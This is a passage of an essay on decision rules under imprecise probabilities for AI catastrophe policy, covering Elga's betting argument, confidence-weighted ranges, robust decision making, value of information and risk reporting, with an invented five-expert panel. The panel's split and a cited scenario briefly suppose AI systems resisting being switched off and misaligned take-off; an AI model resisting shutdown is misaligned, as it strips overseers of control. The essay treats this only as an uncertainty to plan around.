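You know in advance that both offers are coming and that you won't learn anything between them. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. A person with a single probability of rain will always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But suppose your probability is a range from 10% to 80%. Then A's expected result ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and B's from a gain of $10 to a loss of $7.50. E-admissibility and maximality allow you to refuse A and then refuse B, even though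 you would be turning down a certain $5.

Elga rejects several ways out. He rejects betting as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, because you would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and evidence too vague to justify an exact probability can't justify an exact price either. He also rejects narrowing your range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make you accept B, because refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather.

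Another response is to consider the two choices together. You could let yourself refuse A only if you commit to accepting B, or you could judge the two refusals to be irrational as a sequence. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she is offered B, its consequences are the same whether or not she has already refused A, so it is hard to see why her earlier refusal should matter.

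This reply is less convincing for a government, which has to answer for its whole budget and can compare complete plans before the first offer. Accepting both bets is worth $5 at every probability and refusing both is worth nothing, so maximality rules out refusing both. The practical danger is that a ministry judging programmes one at a time might refuse one that is worth its cost only if AI advances quickly and another that is worth its cost only if AI advances slowly, although funding both would be sure to produce a net benefit.

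Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule avoids the problem if you think ahead. You can foresee that if you accept A, you will also accept B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone might lose money. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing at the start, so you accept A.

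The worst-case rule, however, can lead people to pay to avoid information. In White's painted coin example, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 before the toss. Seeing which side landed up widens your range for heads to 0 to 100%, so under the rule you refuse the bet. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. A minister who followed the rule could have the same reason not to read a safety audit.

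Some philosophers accept that refusing both bets can be reasonable. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that someone whose probability is a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if ranges made choosing harder, that wouldn't show that they describe belief badly. People also struggle to choose consistently between goods they can't compare, but few conclude that all goods must be comparable. Elga's argument is a good reason to plan ahead, but a weak reason to make an expert who believes "1% to 20%" report a single number.

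### When everything is allowed

E-admissibility allows both options over a wide range of prices, which doesn't help a government that must choose one. It allows both at any price from about 0.8 to 5.6 units with the averaged range, and from 0.0025 to 17.5 units with the full envelope, a 7,000-fold span.

Some people go much further and conclude that the distant consequences of any action are so uncertain that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Their argument relies on ranges, and a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cites Elga's paper as a reason not to worry about it. But we can reject the argument without giving up ranges, because it also depends on a permissive rule. The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour the precaution even if the range is 0 to 100%.

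Advocates of ranges reply that the evidence sometimes doesn't identify a best option, and that a decision rule should not hide this. The philosopher Isaac Levi treated E-admissibility as only the first step. The decision-maker then chooses among the remaining options using a second test that reflects their values, such as the worst-case rule. Separating the steps lets the public see which part of the decision came from the experts and which from the minister. Another approach, used in robust decision making, is to look for new options that do acceptably well across the whole range of probabilities.

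### Who decides where the range ends

Under permissive rules, a decision can depend on exactly where the range starts. If the organiser left expert A off the panel, the averaged lower end would rise from 3.2% to just over 4%. E-admissibility would then require the government to buy the precaution instead of allowing either choice, even though there was no new evidence about AI.

The ends of a range often depend partly on how cautious the person reporting it is. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives the example of an urn that contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone who reports a range of 25% to 75% for black may have a reason to exclude more extreme values, or may just be less cautious than someone who reports 0 to 100%. More data doesn't fully solve this. After a million draws, half of them black, almost every proportion is still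 logically possible, so someone has to decide which values are too unlikely to include, and a more cautious person will exclude fewer.

Hill's solution is to separate belief from caution. Hill (2013) first proposed, in *Confidence and decision*, that decision-makers should require more confidence in a probability before relying on it when more is at stake. In one example, a governor approves a factory because experts put the chance that its fumes will reach nearby farmland at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers a plan to grow genetically modified crops on the same site. The chance that pollen will reach the farmland is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are both a thousand times larger. Under the usual rules the governor should approve this plan too, because multiplying the benefits and harms by the same amount doesn't change which option is better. Hill thinks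 it is reasonable to refuse, because the estimate can be firm enough for approving the factory but not the crops.

The method has three steps:

1. The experts give several ranges, one inside another. The narrowest contains the probabilities they would rely on for a minor decision, and wider ones express judgements they hold with more confidence.
2. The policymaker decides how much confidence a decision with given stakes requires. This selects one of the ranges.
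3. The policymaker applies an ordinary rule, such as the worst-case rule, to that range.

For the invented panel, the narrowest range could be just the median, 5%, the middle range 3.2% to 22.2%, and the widest 0.01% to 70%. Suppose the precaution costs 3 units instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 12%. If the stakes are low, the government uses 5%, which is below the threshold, and doesn't buy the precaution. If every cost and loss is a thousand times larger, it might use the middle range. At the worst case in that range, 22.2%, the expected loss is 11,100 units without the precaution and 8,550 with it, including its cost, so the government buys it.

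This leaves the person accountable for the decision to judge how cautious to be. The rule is also less useful for AI catastrophe than for factories. In the 2013 version, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome. If that outcome is always the death of a tenth of humanity, the government will always use the widest range, and expert E's 70% will dominate every decision. A version described in the 2018 paper attaches the stakes to the choice as a whole, which makes it easier to treat a small purchase as a low-stakes decision.

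Nested ranges would still be worth collecting, because readers could see which conclusions still hold when they require more confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Defense Intelligence Agency already report confidence separately from probability, as Hill (2019) notes in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*.

### Giving bad possibilities extra weight

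Smooth ambiguity models avoid sharp boundaries altogether. The decision-maker lists the probabilities that might be right, gives each a weight, and works out the expected loss under each. Before averaging, they apply a function that makes large expected losses count for more:

score = Σ weight × φ(expected loss)

Suppose the government gives each expert's best guess a weight of one fifth and squares the expected losses. With the precaution priced at 3 units, this changes the decision:

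| Probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| Plain average | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Average of the squares | 86 | 47 |

The plain average slightly favours not buying, but squaring gives the 20-unit loss under E's probability enough weight that the government buys. All five answers still count, and small changes to the highest one have a limited effect.

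One objection to a smooth model is that if the government can give each probability a weight, it can average them into a single probability of 11.2% and use that. People normally treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as a 10% chance, but a smooth model can treat the two differently. Hill reports the economist Massimo Marinacci's answer that one layer is randomness and the other ignorance, and that a person may reasonably dislike ignorance more.

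Marinacci's answer suits AI catastrophe, where most of the uncertainty is ignorance. But giving each of the five experts a weight of one fifth rests on the same assumption as the arithmetic mean. If a government can't defend those weights, it is using a more complicated formula without a better basis for its decision.

### Choosing with belief functions

If an expert has assigned masses to evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, the government can calculate a lower and an upper expected loss. It counts all the ignorance as no catastrophe for the lower figure and as catastrophe for the upper one. Without the precaution, these are 50 × Belief and 50 × Plausibility. Denœux explains that they are also the lowest and highest expected losses over every probability compatible with the masses, so the government can use all the rules for ranges with belief functions too.

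Smets wanted a single probability for decisions partly because a person forced to bet without one can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose. Replying to Elga in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz makes a similar proposal for ranges, in which a person accepts one precise probability when acting while their actual belief stays imprecise.

With two outcomes, Smets's rule uses the midpoint between Belief and Plausibility, which is the Hurwicz criterion with w at 50%. But Denœux cites a proof that dividing the outcomes differently can move the expected loss anywhere between its lower and upper limits. How the outcomes are divided can therefore have the same effect as a pessimism weight, even if nobody openly chose one.

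For expert A, the masses and the range lead to opposite decisions. A's range of 0.01% to 1% is entirely below the 4% threshold, so no rule favours buying the precaution at its original price of 1 unit. But A also assigned half of the mass to ignorance, which gives a Plausibility of 50%. At that probability, the worst case is 25 without the precaution and 13.5 with it, so the worst-case rule favours buying. Smets's rule also favours buying, because it gives a probability of 25%.

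Only the range includes A's expectation about the missing evidence. A government should use the range if it trusts that expectation, and the masses if it trusts only A's evidence. Expert E's masses don't create this difficulty, because E's Belief equals the 4% threshold. Even if all of E's ignorance turned out well, buying the precaution would be no worse than going without it.

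## Test policies across many futures and report the result

Robust decision making is a method for improving the list of options, which the rules for choosing with a range take as given. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it for deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than asking which future is most likely.

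### How robust decision making works

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, the plans they could follow and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
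3. They use statistics to find the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. Everyone compares the trade-offs between plans, revises the ones that fail too easily and returns to the first step.

RAND used this method in 2007 to help a water supplier in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The agency's 2005 plan, which didn't consider climate change, was to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The analysts tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the years to 2030. They counted the plan as failing under a set of assumptions if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

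The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 runs. Three of the six uncertain factors led to high costs, but only when they occurred together: rain and snow fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. A flexible version of the plan cut the failures to about 30. It kept the same first steps, but the agency would check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and would act if the gap grew too large. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage from the start, which left 25 failures.

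Nobody had worked out how likely each set of assumptions was, so those 25 failures don't amount to a 12.5% chance of failing. The figures also come from the organisation that developed the method, and they show how the plans performed in a model, not whether the agency's customers ended up better off.

### The method applied to the precaution

The government in the last section could buy a precaution for 1 unit that halves the chance of a catastrophe costing 50. Suppose it now doubts that the precaution would work that well, and worries that it might create a separate danger. It tries every combination of these values:

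- **Probability of catastrophe without the precaution (p):** 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 40%, the invented panel's five best guesses.
- **Share of that risk the precaution removes (e):** 25%, 50% or 75%.
- **Side risk, the chance that the precaution causes a separate loss of 50 (q):** 0, 1% or 5%.

That makes 45 futures. In each one, the expected loss is 50p without the precaution and 1 + 50p(1 − e) + 50q with it. The government counts a plan as failing in a future if the plan's expected loss in that future is more than 2 units above the lower of these two.

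| Plan | Failures out of 45 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 9 | Only where the side risk is 5% and p is 10% or less |
| Don't buy | 10 | Mostly where p is 40% |
| Pay 0.2 for a trial that reveals the side risk, then buy unless it is 5% | 2 | Only where p is 40% and the side risk is 5% |

The government found the third plan by looking at where the first one fails. The third plan still fails in two futures, where a catastrophe is so likely that the precaution would be worth having despite the side risk. The government could next revise the plan to go ahead with the precaution anyway if other evidence points to a probability of catastrophe near 40%.

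The weak point is the assumption that a cheap, harmless trial can reveal the side risk. That might be true of a new safety test, but a trial pause in one country wouldn't necessarily show how developers elsewhere would react to a long pause.

### Whether probabilities come back in

Choosing which futures to include involves judging how probable they are. By leaving out 90%, the government treated it as too unlikely to matter, and by counting failures it gave every future the same weight. The two plans failed in almost the same number of futures, but if the government also left out E's 40%, buying now would fail in 9 of the remaining 36 and not buying would fail in only 2.

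The reply is that the counts are meant to show the conditions under which a plan fails, so that people can argue about how likely those conditions are, and shouldn't decide the matter themselves. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running the analysis backward, by asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Here the government mainly has to judge whether the side risk could be as high as 5%, rather than agree on probabilities for all 45 futures. The trial also fails least often whether or not the list includes E's 40%.

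This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to decide which futures are plausible, and the test can't reveal that a plan would fail in a future nobody listed, so including too many futures is safer than including too few.

One fixed assumption can reverse the result of a policy analysis. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and it did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If the two agencies had assumed almost any share other than zero, they would have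 found that the guarantee saved money.

### How far this has gone for AI policy

Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI policy, with a model run over thousands of futures. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) gives water, energy and coastal planning as examples of where RAND uses the method. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) finds that no major AI governance framework, including the European Union's AI Act, contains systematic simulation of how companies would adapt to the rules.

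Several projects have adopted parts of the method. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five futures for testing policies, from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off with severe risks from misaligned systems. For the original 2023 set, the office combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties in 32 ways. It removed the incoherent combinations, and experts voted for the final five from a shortlist of 13. The office doesn't estimate how likely each future is, and policymakers test their plans against the futures by discussion, not calculation. At RAND, Girven reports 52 two-hour crisis exercises based on nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total.

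Other work concentrates on plans that change with events, like the water agency's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to decide in advance what would make them reassess a plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say what they would do in particular emergencies. Some might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha argues for robust decision making but doesn't run a model.

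Language models can write many possible futures cheaply. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used one to write short stories, set in 2029, about harms from generative AI. The model then wrote a second version of each story with the AI Act's transparency rules in force. Six people rated each pair for severity, plausibility and other qualities. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues that such work would be too expensive at scale without generative AI. But ratings of stories measure what readers believe a law would do after they have read a language model's account of its effects.

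*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal, comes closest to the full method. It describes an open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against. Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance and hopes someone else will take up the idea. The author also warns that think tanks using the same model may all miss the same failure.

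We still lack a model of AI risk that people on different sides would accept as a fair test. Lempert and colleagues point out that a model used this way only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions, not predict anything. Such a model is easier to build for a water system, where analysts broadly know how rain, storage and demand are connected. The invented panel's members don't even agree on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI system.

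### What it is worth to find out first

A government can also delay a decision until it learns more. Suppose the precaution now costs 3 units and, before deciding whether to buy it, the government could pay for research that shows which of the panel's two groups is right about switching off dangerous systems. The first group is A and B, whose average probability of catastrophe is 0.55%. The second is C, D and E, whose average is 18.3%. If the government considers each of the five experts equally likely to be right, the first group has a 40% chance of being right and the second has a 60% chance.

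| Choice | Expected loss if A and B are right | Expected loss if C, D and E are right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | 0.28 | 9.17 | 5.61 |
| Buy | 3.14 | 7.58 | 5.81 |
| Find out, then choose | 0.28 | 7.58 | 4.66 |

The value of information is the difference between the best choice available now and the choice the government could make after finding out:

5.61 − 4.66 = 0.95 units

The government should therefore spend up to 0.95 units on finding the answer, almost a third of what the precaution costs. That limit has to cover the expected harm from waiting as well as the research, because a catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

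At the original price of 1 unit, the value of the answer falls to 0.35, because the government would buy the precaution anyway and would save money only if it learned that A and B are right. At a price of 10, the precaution would be too expensive even if C, D and E were right, so the answer is worth nothing to the government, although it could change everyone's forecasts.

Research rarely gives a certain answer. If a study has an 80% chance of pointing to the right group, whichever group that is, its value at the 3-unit price falls from 0.95 to 0.53. The value also depends on how likely each group is to be right, which can't be worked out from the experts' answers. If the government gave C, D and E only a 20% chance of being right, even a certain answer would be worth 0.32.

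### Setting a limit on AI risk

Some governments and companies want a fixed risk threshold instead of a new calculation for every decision. A risk threshold is a level of risk at which someone must act, for example by delaying the release of an AI model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies mostly use yes-or-no limits on what a model can do, and treat a model below the limit as safe. Many of these limits also rely on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant", although one company, Magic, specifies a tenfold cut in the cost of certain cyberattacks.

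Laws can set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than expert surveys do. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, a California law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The invented panel's question covers only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so the panel's answers can't show whether a model crosses California's threshold.

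In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no limits with probabilities from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one, given the variables that influence it. For an invented example, suppose experts see a 30% chance that a new model can run a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) without human help. They think losses from phishing have a 40% chance of doubling if it can, and 5% if it can't. The probability of a doubling is then:

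0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%

If a test shows that the model can run a campaign, the probability rises to 40%. A real network would have many more variables. The paper's sketch for phishing includes how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets and how much they can automate. Some of the evidence is good. In one experiment cited in the paper, 54% of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated system, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing.

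A regulator using a network still has to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Suppose the regulator's limit is a 20% chance of a doubling, and the experts will only say that the 40% in the example could be anything from 20% to 60%. The overall probability before the test is then between 9.5% and 21.5%, which includes the limit. The regulator needs to decide beforehand whether the middle or the upper end of the range has to be below the limit.

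Another problem is that Jackson and colleagues would combine the experts' opinions about each variable in the network into one distribution, which would hide a split like the one between A and E. An organiser could avoid this by running the network separately for each group of experts. Larger networks also need far more judgements, because the number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of linked variables. Nobody has data on intolerable AI risks to check the results against.

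In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI developers model the risks and state their uncertainty, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits policymakers have set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI systems, because developers can't fully explain how the systems work. A regulator assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe would therefore depend more on uncertain probabilities.

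### Words, numbers and confidence

Whoever reports the result has to describe both the probability and the evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale for each. Its likelihood scale gives standard phrases for ranges of probability. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*, note that the organisation has long struggled to describe and communicate uncertainty.

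Readers often misunderstand the phrases. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK what probability they thought five of them meant:

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median answer | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 0 and 95% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 0 and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 2% and 100% |
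| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 20% and 100% |

Budescu and colleagues found earlier that printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduces misunderstanding. But even if everyone understood the phrases, they would suit AI catastrophe badly, because C's 5%, D's 10% and even 30% would all be "unlikely".

Bodenberger and Thommes also tested whether describing a probability in words changes people's decisions. Before giving their interpretations, the same 149 people received lottery tickets that paid £2 for a win and described the chance of winning in words. Another 51 people saw the chance as a number. Everyone stated the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. For a 75% chance, the average price was £1.54 among people who saw the number and £1.40 among those who saw "likely". Misunderstanding the word doesn't fully explain the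 difference, because people who took "likely" to mean about 75% still set a price 23 pence lower than people who saw the number, after adjusting for differences such as age and gender.

This is modest evidence for using numbers. The group that saw them was small, and the gap between £1.54 and £1.40 could plausibly be due to chance. For small probabilities, which matter most here, the two groups showed no clear difference. Both valued a ticket with a 1% chance of winning at about 75 pence, although it was worth 2 pence on average. They drew each ticket from an urn of only ten, so they may have assumed that at least one was a winner. A report on AI catastrophe should therefore give numbers and help readers understand the small ones.

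The report should state confidence separately from the probability. "A 5% probability, with low confidence" can reassure readers that the danger is both small and doubtful. A clearer version is "The median is 5%, but there is little direct evidence, and the true risk could be much higher or lower."

### A one-page report

An organiser can fit the main results on one page. The tables below show how the report would look for the invented panel. The first gives each expert's answers:

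| Expert | Best guess | Range | Support for | Support against | Ignorance | Weight from seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.50 | 42% |
| B | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 1% to 15% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 52% |
| D | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E | 40% | 10% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 6% |

The second covers the panel as a whole:

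| Item | Invented panel |
|---|---|
| Event and date | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, before the end of 2100. "Directly" still needs a definition. |
| Date of the survey and choice of experts | Not recorded. A real report must give both. |
| Answer format | Percentages, then a logarithmic scale with reference events. |
| Combined answer | Median 5%. The arithmetic mean is 11.2% and the geometric mean of odds 3.2%. |
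| Range | 0.01% to 70% across all five experts. No single probability is acceptable to more than three of them. |
| Format gap | None in the median. A's answers differed 20-fold, and A kept the higher one. Five people are too few to measure the effect of the format. |
| Effect of wording | Not tested. |
| Repeat after a month | The median expert's answer changed by a factor of two. |
| Seed questions | 20 questions. Weighting by the results lowers the mean to about 5%, but the questions don't test skill at forecasting catastrophes. |
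| Clusters | A and B think people can switch dangerous systems off. C, D and E expect such systems to resist. |
| Confidence | Low. There is little direct evidence, and the experts disagree about how AI systems will behave. |
| Choices that change within the range | A precaution that halves the risk of a 50-unit loss is worth 1 unit if the probability is above 4%, as C, D and E believe. It is worth 3 units only above 12%, as E alone believes. |
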